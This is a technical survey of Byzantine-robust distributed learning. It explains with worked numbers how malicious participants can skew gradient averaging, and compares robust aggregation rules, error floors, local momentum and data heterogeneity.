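Payments deter participants who weigh gains against costs. A Byzantine participant may not weigh them, so the server has to limit the damage by how it combines messages. A plain average provides no such limit. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one Byzantine participant who knows the other messages can make the average equal any vector it chooses.

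### One message sets the average

Suppose a model has a single parameter and five honest participants send the gradients 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, which average 4. A sixth participant can turn the average into any number U by sending

6U − 20,

because the honest messages sum to 20. If it sends −20, the average is zero and the model does not move. If it sends −44, the average is −4 and the model moves the wrong way at full speed. Suppose the model is at 10, the step size is 0.1 and the participant would like it to be at 50. The average then has to be −400, so it sends −2,420, and the model arrives in one round.

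The same attack works for vectors and for any fixed non-zero weights. If the server computes Σ λᵢmᵢ, the last participant can make the result equal U by sending (U − Σ_{i<N} λᵢmᵢ)/λ_N. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would prevent this, but the server would have to know which participant it is. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest messages exactly, because an error in its estimate of their sum shifts the plain average by only 1/N of that error.

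One obvious repair, picking the message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, withstands one Byzantine participant but not two, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. If two join the five honest participants and send 580 and 100, the 580 moves the average of all seven messages to exactly 100, which is the other Byzantine participant's message. The average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the messages, so the server picks 100.

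### Seven messages under robust rules

A robust aggregation rule limits how far outlying messages can move the aggregate. Suppose the five honest messages are unchanged, with an average of 4, and both Byzantine participants send 100, so N = 7 and b = 2.

If five honest participants send 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 for one coordinate and two Byzantine participants both send 100, the coordinate-wise median is 5. If the two sent −100 instead, it would be 2. Whatever they send, the median stays between 2 and 5.

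To compute the **trimmed mean**, the server discards the b largest and b smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Here that leaves 3, 5 and 9, which average 5.67. The server needs an upper limit on b to set how many values it discards.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all messages. With one parameter, it is the ordinary median. The total distance is 203 at 5, and 204 at both 4 and 6. With many parameters, the geometric median treats each message as a whole.

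**Krum**, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to its N − b − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the message with the lowest score. With three neighbours each, the message 3 scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, the message 2 scores 11, and each 100 scores 17,306, so Krum outputs 3. The MultiKrum variant averages the m messages with the lowest scores. With m = 5, it averages the honest messages and gets exactly 4.

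Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced **centred clipping** in 2021. The server starts from a reference point, often its result from the previous round, and computes each message's difference from it. It shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, averages all the differences and adds the average to the reference. With a reference of 3 and τ = 4, the differences −2, −1, 0, 2, 6, 97, 97 become −2, −1, 0, 2, 4, 4, 4. They average 1.57, so the result is 4.57. The rule depends on a good reference and a sensible τ.

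Extreme messages are the easy case. Suppose the two Byzantine participants both send 7, a value that an honest participant might have sent.

| Rule | Both send 100 | Both send 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31.4 | 4.86 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5 | 5 |
| Geometric median | 5 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.67 | 5 |
| Krum | 3 | 7 |
| MultiKrum, m = 5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Centred clipping | 4.57 | 4.57 |

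Krum now picks a Byzantine message. Each 7 is at distance 0 from the other 7 and distance 2 from 5 and 9, so its score is 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, just below the best honest message's score of 9. The attackers could raise both messages to about 7.7 and Krum would still pick one of them. The plain average does better here than most of the rules meant to replace it, which matters later in the report, when the attackers can only corrupt labels.

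A preparatory step can improve most of these rules. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces every message with the average of its N − b nearest messages, itself included, before applying a robust rule. When both attackers send 100, all five honest messages become 4 and the attackers' two become 43.4. The median is then 4, the average of the original honest messages.

### Measuring robustness, and why half is the limit

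Allouah and colleagues also introduced the usual measure of how good a rule is. A rule A is (b, κ)-robust if, for any N messages and any set H of N − b of them,

‖A(m₁, …, m_N) − m̄_H‖² ≤ κ · (1/(N−b)) · Σ_{i∈H} ‖mᵢ − m̄_H‖²,

where m̄_H is the average over H. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest messages. The condition covers every set H because the server does not know which one is honest.

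No rule can have κ = 0 once b is at least 1. Suppose N − b messages are 0 and b messages are 1. The honest ones may be exactly the zeros. Their spread is then zero, so the rule has to output 0. But the honest set may instead contain all b ones and N − 2b of the zeros. Its average is b/(N−b) and its spread is b(N−2b)/(N−b)². Dividing the squared error by the spread gives

κ ≥ b/(N − 2b).

For N = 7 and b = 2 the limit is 2/3. The limit grows without bound as b approaches N/2, the breakdown point, where no rule can work. If half the messages are 0 and half are 1, either half may be the honest one, so the output would have to be both 0 and 1.

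The argument assumes that the server has only the messages. Some methods give the server its own clean dataset to check messages against, but Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that such a dataset is often unavailable.

For 100 participants, the values of κ that researchers have proved look like this.

| Rule | b = 1 | b = 10 | b = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.125 | 2 |
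| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 5.9 | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| MultiKrum, m = N − b | 1.3 | 2.6 | 17.3 |

The first three rows come from the formulas of Allouah and colleagues. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) supplies the other two and gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. The figures are guaranteed upper bounds, so the true values may be lower. For Krum with b = 1 the true value is at least 0.98, so the high figure is not just an artefact of the proof. For MultiKrum it is between 0.04 and 1.3. Mixing the messages before aggregating them reduces κ to order b/N for any rule whose κ is bounded.

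### From an unlimited error to a bounded one

In the recursion from the first section, let e(t) be the difference between the server's combined gradient and the true gradient ∇F(x(t)). With a plain average, ‖e(t)‖ has no ceiling, so one message can undo any number of good rounds. A (b, κ)-robust rule gives it one. Let s be the root-mean-square distance of the honest messages from their own average, and r the distance of that average from the true gradient. Then

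‖e(t)‖ ≤ √κ · s + r.

If the right-hand side never exceeds E, the floors from the first section apply with E as the size of the error. They are a distance of E/μ for strongly convex losses and an excess loss of E times the diameter of the allowed region for losses that are only convex.

This ceiling can be well above the error that attackers can actually cause. For example, the five honest messages 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 have s = 2.83. For N = 7 and b = 2, the median's proved κ is 11.1, which allows an error of 9.4 from the honest average, but the two attackers can cause an error of at most 2.

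If all honest participants send the same message, s = 0 and the rule returns that message, whatever the attackers do. Attackers can therefore exploit only disagreement among honest participants, which comes from sampling noise and differences in their data. Ruan and colleagues prove that for smooth losses, sampling noise alone can keep the squared gradient norm in robust SGD from falling below a level of order κσ², which does not shrink as more participants join.

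### The first convergence theorems

Blanchard and colleagues proved that SGD with Krum reaches a basin where the gradient is small, without assuming convexity. They assumed that all honest participants draw from the same data and that 2b + 2 < N. The basin is wide, extending to gradients as long as 7.3 times the standard deviation of one honest message for N = 7 and b = 2, and 20.8 times for N = 100 and b = 10, so the guarantee gets worse as the group grows. For the κ of about 6.6 in the table, the corresponding error is roughly 2.6 standard deviations.

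*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) proposed taking the geometric median of group averages. With 100 participants in 20 groups of five, each group's average has a fifth of the noise variance of a single participant's gradient. But one Byzantine participant can corrupt its whole group's average, so ten in different groups can corrupt half the averages, enough to make the geometric median unreliable.

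Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how accurate a robust method can be when data are limited. Each participant holds n examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, and computes its gradient over all of them in every round. A share α = b/N is Byzantine. For smooth, μ-strongly convex losses, the distance to the minimiser falls geometrically to a floor of 2Δ/μ. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters,

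Δ = α/√n + 1/√(nN) for the trimmed mean, and

Δ = α/√n + 1/√(nN) + 1/n for the median.

The median needs the gradient's distribution to have only bounded variance and limited skewness. The trimmed mean needs an upper limit on α and a distribution with thinner tails, so that extreme gradients are very rare.

The term 1/√(nN) is the ordinary error of learning from nN examples, and it shrinks as participants join. The term α/√n does not depend on N, so only more data per participant reduces it. With n = 10,000 and α = 10%, both terms equal 0.001 at 100 participants. At 10,000 participants the first has fallen to 0.0001 and the second is still 0.001. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a smaller error than these two terms, even when the task is just to estimate a mean, because honest gradients scatter by about 1/√n and a share α of well-chosen messages can shift the apparent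 centre of that scatter by about α/√n.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the theorem bounds the excess loss after LR/Δ rounds by about 16RΔ, where R is the starting distance to the minimiser. It does not guarantee that the loss stays within this bound if training continues. The floor in the strongly convex case corresponds to an excess loss of order Δ²/μ.

Large models strain these theorems. The median's requires the number of participants to exceed the number of parameters by a logarithmic factor, which rules out a hundred firms training a neural network. The trimmed mean escapes that condition, but its floor grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees*

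According to a 2022 paper, if nothing is known beyond a variance limit of σ² in every direction, coordinate-wise rules have errors of order σ√(αd) with d parameters, while the best rules achieve σ√α. With a million parameters, the gap is a factor of 1,000. This is consistent with the table of κ, where d does not appear, because κ multiplies the total spread over all parameters, which can itself be d times the spread in any one direction.

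Yin and colleagues also tested their rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The Byzantine participants replaced every label y with 9 − y and computed their gradients normally. For logistic regression with 40 participants, two of them Byzantine, accuracy under the plain average fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean.

### Catching cheaters by their running totals

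Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied SGD in which each participant computes one fresh stochastic gradient per round. They assumed that all honest participants draw from the same distribution and that every honest gradient is within V of the true one. Their method uses the fact that, over T rounds, an honest participant's noise partly cancels and adds up to only about V√T, while a bias of size c in a fixed direction adds up to cT.

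The server therefore keeps a running total of each participant's messages and permanently removes anyone whose total strays too far from the majority's. A participant can push by no more than about V/√T per round without being removed. A cheater could still vary the direction of its messages as the model moves, so that they cancel in the total but always do harm. To catch this, the server keeps a second running total, of each message's product with the model's displacement from its starting point. It also ignores any single message that is far from most of the others.

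For smooth convex losses on a region of diameter D, the excess loss is at most of order

LD²/T + DV/√(NT) + α · DV/√T,

leaving out logarithms. The first two terms are those of honest SGD. The third does not shrink with N, but it does shrink with T, so there is no error floor. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reduce the excess loss to ε, with L, D and V treated as constants.

| Loss | Honest participants | Extra rounds for a Byzantine share α |
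|---|---|---|
| Convex | 1/ε + 1/(Nε²) | α²/ε² |
| Strongly convex | 1/μ + 1/(μNε) | α²/(με) |

For a convex loss with ε = 0.001 and α = 10%, the formulas give 21,000 rounds with 100 participants and 11,100 rounds with 10,000 participants. If everyone were honest, the larger group would need only 1,100. Beyond about 1/α² participants, here 100, adding more hardly speeds up training. Alistarh and colleagues prove that the extra term due to Byzantine participants is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors.

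The server has to store a total as long as the model for every participant, and it has to know V and D to set its thresholds. The analysis also assumes that all participants have the same data, because an honest participant with unusual data would build up a biased total too, and the server would expel it. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction.

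### What robustness costs when nobody cheats

A robust rule discards information even when all messages are honest. If the messages have Gaussian noise, the median of a large group has about 1.57 times the variance of the average, so training needs up to 57% more rounds once noise dominates the error. A trimmed mean that cuts 10% from each end needs only about 6% more. Krum can need far more because it passes on a single message. Alistarh and colleagues point out that it may therefore gain no speed from having more participants. With 100 honest participants, it could need up to 100 times as many rounds as the average. MultiKrum is appealing largely because it averages several messages instead.

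Skewed messages add a bias as well. The median of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 is 3, and their average is 4. If honest gradients are skewed in the same direction in every round, the median has a constant error e, and training settles away from the minimiser even with no attacker present. This bias causes the 1/n term in the median's rate. It shrinks as n grows because averaging more examples makes each participant's gradient more symmetric.

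The median's bias can be large when messages form two groups. If 51 of 100 honest participants send 0 and 49 send 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.49, almost one standard deviation away. Differences between participants' data can produce such groups, and then larger batches do not help.

### When attackers can only corrupt labels

The Byzantine model lets attackers send any message, but some attackers can do much less. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a secure email system that trains a spam filter. Hackers may be able to mark spam as legitimate, but the organisation's own software still computes the gradients. Peng and colleagues show that a plain average can then be a better choice than a robust aggregator.

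The reason is that a false label can make a gradient wrong but not arbitrarily long. In softmax regression, a standard classifier, an example's gradient is its features multiplied by the predicted probabilities minus the label, coded as 0 or 1 for each class. Those differences stay between −1 and 1 whatever the label. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned participant's gradient and the honest average gradient. If a share α of participants is poisoned, the plain average is

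(1 − α) · honest average + α · poisoned average,

so its error is at most αA. A robust rule has an error of at most ρξ, where ξ is the distance of the most unusual honest gradient from the honest average and ρ plays the part of √κ. Since ρ is at least α/(1−2α) for moderate α, the plain average has the better guarantee whenever A is no larger than ξ.

That happens when honest participants' data differ greatly. If each one holds examples of a single class, ξ is as large as A, up to constants. Peng and colleagues compare the remaining squared gradients in this case, again leaving out constants:

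| Rule | Formula | α = 10% | α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | α²ξ² | 0.01 ξ² | 0.09 ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | α²ξ²/(1−2α)² | 0.016 ξ² | 0.56 ξ² |
| Centred clipping | αξ² | 0.1 ξ² | 0.3 ξ² |
| FABA | α²ξ²/(1−3α)² | 0.02 ξ² | 9 ξ² |

FABA repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average. The plain average matches the lower bound for any algorithm that treats all participants alike, and its guarantee holds even if most participants are poisoned.

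If honest participants have similar data, ξ is small while A remains large, and the comparison reverses. The experiments show both cases, with ten participants training on MNIST and one of them flipping its labels as in the tests by Yin and colleagues. When the researchers divided the images at random, softmax regression did clearly worse under the plain average than under the robust rules, which did nearly as well as training without an attack. When each participant held a single digit, every rule lost accuracy and the plain average lost least. Small neural networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, gave the same result when each participant held one class, and the trimmed mean failed in that setting. A participant with the only images of a digit looks like an outlier, so a robust rule suppresses information that only that participant can provide.

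The result holds only if the attacker cannot alter the gradient itself. Where participants run their own software, nothing bounds A, and one participant can again send a message of −2,420. The server could restore a bound by rejecting every message longer than some length R. Byzantine participants could then no longer move the model far in one round, but they could still stall training. With one Byzantine participant among ten, a message of length R can cancel an honest average gradient of length R/9, so training can stop wherever the true gradient has length at most R/9.

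## Small errors repeated in every round

Taking the median of participants' messages, or limiting the norm of each message, stops Byzantine participants from moving the model far in one round. But training takes thousands of rounds, and an error too small to stand out in any one round can still determine where the model ends up if it is repeated.

### Noise cancels and a steady push adds up

The arithmetic behind the running totals of Alistarh and colleagues also applies to the error in the combined gradient. Over T rounds, a fixed push of size c adds up to cT, while noise from honest workers with standard deviation s adds up to only about s√T. The two totals are equal after about (s/c)² rounds. If c is a tenth of s, this happens after about 100 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds the total push is about ten times the total noise.

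Robust rules let such pushes through because they only suppress messages that look unusual. Suppose ten of 100 participants are Byzantine, and the model has a single parameter whose gradient carries Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The ten always send a value one σ above the true gradient. About 16% of honest messages lie at least that high, so an outlier test would not flag the ten. The median still moves up by about 0.14σ, because 50 of the 90 honest messages now have to lie below it. Random scatter in the median is about 0.13σ, which hides the shift in any one round. Over 10,000 rounds, the shifts add up to about 1,400σ and the scatter to about 13σ.

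The model settles 0.14σ/μ from the minimiser of a strongly convex loss, by the formula e/μ from the first section. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the model can keep drifting.

### Two experiments from 2019

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, trained image classifiers with 51 participants, some of them corrupt. The corrupt participants agreed to shift every parameter by the same 1 to 1.5 standard deviations in each round. They could estimate the honest average and spread from their own data, so they did not need to see anyone else's messages.

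On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the participants were corrupt and shifted their updates by one standard deviation. The network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The paper reports the drops in accuracy as percentages, which must be relative to that 59.6%, since the largest drop exceeds it.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
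| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select messages, then takes a trimmed mean of them. When all 51 participants shifted their messages by the same amount, accuracy was 20.9%, so Krum did about as badly with one fifth of them corrupt as with all of them corrupt.

If honest noise has standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, two honest messages lie about σ√(2d) apart. A message that differs from the honest mean by σ in every parameter is about as far from an honest message. But the corrupt messages are identical, so the distance between them is zero. Krum selects for messages with close neighbours, so it can select a corrupt one. Even with 5% of participants corrupt, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%.

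The plain average did best because it dilutes the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. The robust rules discard honest messages from the opposite tail, which gives the corrupt ones more weight. The ranking was the same on MNIST with 12 corrupt participants and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. A server can't go back to the average, though, because one huge message would then control the model. Smaller shifts also let the corrupt participants plant a hidden response to chosen images while lowering ordinary accuracy on MNIST by less than one percentage point, so a server that monitors only test accuracy would probably miss it.

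*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) shows that a small error can reverse the direction of an update. A small step lowers the loss only if the combined gradient has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point broadly the same way. A robust rule keeps the combined gradient within a certain distance of the true one, but near a minimum the true gradient becomes shorter than that distance, so the combined gradient can point the wrong way. In the paper's example, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine participants send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way although the error is only 0.2.

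When just under half of the participants are Byzantine and all send values on one side of the honest ones, the median becomes the most extreme honest message on that side. Xie and colleagues prove that the median then points the wrong way on average whenever every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller in magnitude than σ/√(N−b−1). For N = 25 participants, b = 12 of them Byzantine, this bound is 0.29σ. With Gaussian noise, the reversal happens for coordinates up to about 1.67σ.

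Xie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, averaging ten runs. In each round, 12 randomly chosen participants (48%) attacked the median, or 11 (44%) attacked Krum, starting after the model had made some progress. The paper shows the loss of accuracy only as curves. Training with the median failed when the attackers sent messages opposing the gradient and stalled when they sent zeros. Krum failed against short reversed messages but withstood long ones. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum only against long ones, so they had not seen the problem. Xie and colleagues also suspect that the label flipping used by Yin and colleagues was a weak test of the median, because it probably produces errors on both sides of the honest messages.

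### What a server loses by forgetting

Neither experiment rules out that a cleverer median would do better. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that it would not, as long as the rule ignores who sent what. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the messages of each round are shuffled among the participants. All the rules compared in the previous section belong to this class. So does centred clipping with the previous result as its reference, because the server remembers its own output and not the senders. For any such method there is a strongly convex loss on which the excess loss stays at or above a level of order

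(b/N) · σ²/μ,

however long the run, provided that b is at least 4(1 + ln T).

The proof builds two training runs that the server cannot tell apart. One version has 1,000 participants, σ = 1 and μ = 0.1.

- Everyone is honest. Each participant's gradient is 0.1x − 7.07 with probability 2%, and 0.1x otherwise. The average gradient is 0.1x − 0.141, so the minimiser is 1.41.
- 120 participants are Byzantine. Every honest gradient is exactly 0.1x, so the minimiser is 0. In each round about 20 of the Byzantine participants send 0.1x − 7.07.

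The server receives the same mixture of messages in both runs, so any model it chooses is wrong in at least one of them. The best compromise, 0.71, has an excess loss of 0.025 in both.

A server that recorded what each participant sent could tell the two runs apart within about a hundred rounds. If everyone is honest, each participant sends the rare value in 2% of rounds. Under attack, 120 participants send it in about 17% of rounds and the others never send it.

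Methods with memory can avoid the error floor only if the same participants are Byzantine in every round. If the Byzantine participants can differ from round to round, as in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, the floor applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that nobody can take on a new identity.

The theorem's bound is also a worst case over types of noise, and its proof relies on rare, large gradients. The floor can be lower under Gaussian noise. In the example with ten Byzantine participants in 100, the median then has a floor of about 0.01σ²/μ, which is proportional to the square of the Byzantine share rather than to the share itself.

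Larger batches also lower the error floor, but they require more computation in each round. Alistarh and colleagues use running totals to remove the floor without larger batches, though only for convex losses and bounded noise.

### Local momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is simpler. Each honest participant sends a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one:

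mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t−1).

This is local momentum, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. With β = 0.9, the latest gradient has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, then 0.081 and so on. The noise in different rounds is independent, so the variance of the running average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

0.01 · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.01/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.053.

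The variance falls to about a nineteenth, and the standard deviation to 0.23σ. A constant push c does not shrink, because the weights add up to 1. A participant that always adds one σ to its gradient is one standard deviation from the honest average without averaging and 4.4 away with it, far enough for a robust rule to detect. A Byzantine participant can skip the averaging and send a message just inside the narrower spread. But its push is then less than a quarter as large, and the floor it causes, which depends on the square of the push, is about 5% of what it was.

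The averaging has to happen before the server combines the messages. If the server applies momentum to the combined gradient, it averages errors that have already got through the robust rule, and the theorem about shuffled messages still applies.

Momentum also limits the step size, because the running average contains old gradients. Their mean age is nine rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 rounds at β = 0.99. The model must not move far in that time, so the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues sets 1 − β to 8Lγ. With β = 0.9 the step size γ is then 1/(80L), far below the usual limit of about 1/L. Momentum also gives less protection in early rounds, since the running average starts from a single noisy gradient. The effect of that gradient on the variance takes about 15 rounds to fall to 5% of its initial size at β = 0.9, and about 150 rounds at β = 0.99.

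With a fixed β the floor is lower but still there. It disappears only if β approaches 1 as the run gets longer and the steps get shorter. In that case the average squared gradient of a smooth loss is at most of order

σ · √((1/N + b/N)/T),

which goes to zero. With ten Byzantine participants among 100, the formula asks for 11 times as many rounds as with honest participants only, ignoring constants. The constants are not small. For centred clipping, the proof puts a factor of 4,000 in front of b/N and needs b/N to be at most 10%. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise either number.

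In experiments, the method did much better than that. The experiments used a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine (11 for the attack on the gradient's direction). Momentum generally helped every rule, most of all against the two attacks from 2019. Centred clipping with momentum did almost as well as training without attackers.

The median's bias when nobody cheats, described in the previous section, also recurs in every round. In another test by Karimireddy and colleagues, 16 honest participants computed gradients from single MNIST images, with each class half as common as the one before. Under the median and the geometric median, accuracy stopped at 75%, the combined share of the two most common classes, because the rules treated the gradients of all other classes as outliers. Ruan and colleagues also trained on MNIST without attackers, using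 17 participants with similar data and batches of one image. Robust rules did much worse than the plain average without momentum, and about as well with it. Momentum averages gradients over rounds, which reduces the bias just as a larger batch would.

Local momentum requires participants that return often. In the character-recognition simulation of Dorner and colleagues, a writer took part only about once in 1,200 rounds. By the time a writer returned, their earlier gradients had been computed on a very different model, so averaging them would do little good.

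### Correcting old gradients, and sending less

Running averages go stale as the model moves, and momentum-based variance reduction corrects for this. Each participant computes the gradient of its current batch at both the current and previous models, then adds the difference to its running average before mixing in the new gradient. Because both gradients use the same examples, most of the noise cancels, leaving mostly the change in the gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the squared gradient then falls like T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Cutting it a hundredfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000 times, though each round needs two gradients. The proof also needs a stronger assumption, that the gradient of each batch, not just the average gradient, changes smoothly with the model.

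*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) takes a running average of the running average of gradients. With β = 0.9 at both stages, this halves the variance of single momentum to 0.026σ², but it also doubles the average age of the gradients to 18 rounds. Single momentum with the same average age has a variance of 0.027σ², so by this measure the second stage brings almost no benefit.

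The second average helps when participants compress their messages. In Li and colleagues' method, the server keeps a copy of each participant's last vector, and each participant sends only the largest entries of the change, a tenth of all entries in their experiments. Compression distorts each honest message differently, which widens the spread again and gives attackers more room. The second average smooths out these distortions. In the resulting bound, compression affects only terms that become negligible at high accuracy, and these terms are smaller than in an earlier method with single momentum. The theorem does not support Li and colleagues' claim that their method speeds up as more participants join when there are no attackers, because one of its noise terms does not depend on the number of participants.

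The experiments used a small classification task with 20 participants, eight of them Byzantine, and four attacks. Double momentum kept the spread among honest participants about as low as an older method that sometimes computes full gradients. Adding variance reduction kept the spread low even after the model had converged, and training was faster.

### Steps of fixed length

All these theorems assume a smooth loss, with curvature below a fixed L. Even x⁴ violates this assumption, because its curvature, 12x², grows without limit. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent on x⁴ diverges from any starting point more than about 7.1 from zero. A weaker condition, (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, lets the curvature grow with the slope, up to L₀ + L₁‖∇F(x)‖. The function x⁴ satisfies it with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1.

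Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, handle such losses by dividing the combined momentum by its own length. Every step then has length γ, and a Byzantine participant can influence only its direction. They show that, apart from a small term of order γ², a step lowers the loss if the combined vector is off by less than half the length of the true gradient. This requirement is strict near a minimum, where the true gradient is short but a step in a wrong direction is as long as any other. The method therefore relies on momentum to shrink the spread among honest participants. If participants have the same data, the gradient norm falls to zero like T^(−1/4).

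In the experiments, three of the 20 participants were Byzantine. On MNIST, with each participant holding only a few digits, the normalised method reached about 86% accuracy against attackers that reversed their gradients, compared with 77–79% for ordinary momentum with a constant step size and 82% with a shrinking one. Normalising did not clearly help against flipped labels or against attackers that behaved honestly at first. Bolatov and colleagues also found that β values from 0.9 to 0.99 worked better than any lower value.

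### Which losses the guarantees cover

The floor for methods without memory is a theorem about strongly convex losses, while most results on momentum concern non-convex ones. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition connects the two. It requires

‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ · (F(x) − F(x⋆))

for all x, so the gradient can be small only where the loss is nearly minimal. Every μ-strongly convex loss satisfies it, and so do some non-convex ones. The loss from the first section that is quadratic near 0 and straight further out does not, because its slope stays at 1 while the loss keeps growing.

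The table assumes that participants have the same data and shows how fast the error shrinks with the number of rounds T.

| Method | Squared gradient, smooth non-convex loss | Excess loss, Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rule, no momentum (Ruan and colleagues) | 1/√T, down to a floor of order κσ² | 1/T, down to a floor of order κσ²/μ |
| Local momentum (Karimireddy and colleagues) | 1/√T | no theorem |
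| Local momentum (Ruan and colleagues) | 1/√T | 1/T |
| Momentum with variance reduction (Karimireddy and colleagues) | 1/T^(2/3) | no theorem |
| Double momentum, compressed (Li and colleagues) | 1/√T | 1/T |
| The same with variance reduction (Li and colleagues) | 1/T^(2/3) | 1/T |
| Normalised steps (Bolatov and colleagues) | 1/√T, also under (L₀, L₁)-smoothness | no theorem |

Where the table lists no theorem for strongly convex losses, the non-convex result still gives a bound, because under strong convexity a small gradient implies a small excess loss. This bound has the slower rate in the middle column.

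For losses that are convex but meet neither condition, none of these papers bounds the excess loss directly. However, convexity gives F(x) − F(x⋆) ≤ ‖∇F(x)‖ · R if the model stays within distance R of the minimiser. A squared gradient norm of order 1/√T therefore gives a bound on the excess loss of order T^(−1/4). Reducing that bound a hundredfold takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many when using the running totals of Alistarh and colleagues.

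## Honest participants whose data differ

Local momentum averages out gradient noise but not differences between participants' data. For example, a hospital that treats mostly children sends unusual gradients throughout training, and averaging them over time does not bring them closer to other hospitals' gradients. A server that limits the influence of unusual messages therefore limits that hospital's influence too.

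### Liars and unusual data can look the same

Suppose 20 participants train a model with a single parameter x, and there is no gradient noise. Sixteen participants send x, the gradient of ½x², and the other four send x − 5, the gradient of ½(x − 5)². If all 20 are honest, their average loss is smallest at x = 1. If the four are Byzantine, only the loss of the honest sixteen counts, and it is smallest at x = 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any method ends at the same model in both. The worst-case excess loss is smallest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.125 in both cases.

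The previous section used a similar pair of runs for gradient noise, but a server that recorded who sent what could tell those runs apart within about a hundred rounds. Here the four participants send the same unusual gradient in every round whether they are honest or not, so longer training, larger batches and complete records don't help the server tell the runs apart.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem. Let G² bound the average squared distance between an honest participant's true gradient and the honest average. For μ-strongly convex losses, no method can then guarantee an excess loss below

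(b/N) · G²/(8μ).

(The proof in the paper arrives at twice this value because it drops the factor ½ from the loss.)

The server's position is actually somewhat worse. Perhaps the four unusual participants are honest and four of the other sixteen are lying, by sending x like the rest. The honest minimiser is then 20/16 = 1.25. Between 0 and 1.25 the best compromise is 0.625, with an excess loss of 0.195. In general this version of the argument gives a lower limit of

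b · G² / (8μ(N − 2b)).

If 16 of the 20 messages are identical, those 16 may be all the honest ones. Their spread would then be zero, so a (b, κ)-robust aggregation rule has to return exactly their message rather than a compromise with the other four. Training therefore ends at 0. If the true minimiser is 1.25, the excess loss is 0.78, four times that of the best compromise. Even if all 20 participants are honest, it is 0.5.

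### Copying an honest participant

Gradient noise hides the attacks in the previous section. Karimireddy and colleagues designed an attack that exploits differences between honest participants' data. In their mimic attack, every Byzantine participant copies the messages of the same honest participant. Each copy is plausible, but together they make that participant's data count several times over.

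They tested the attack on MNIST with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them up, so each honest participant held only one or two digits. A separate test had 20 honest participants, no attacker, and some digits that were much rarer than others. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | Same, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Same, with bucketing |
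|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When participants had similar data, every rule reached at least 90% accuracy under the mimic attack. With sorted data, Krum and the medians did much worse than the plain average, because they follow whatever most participants seem to agree on.

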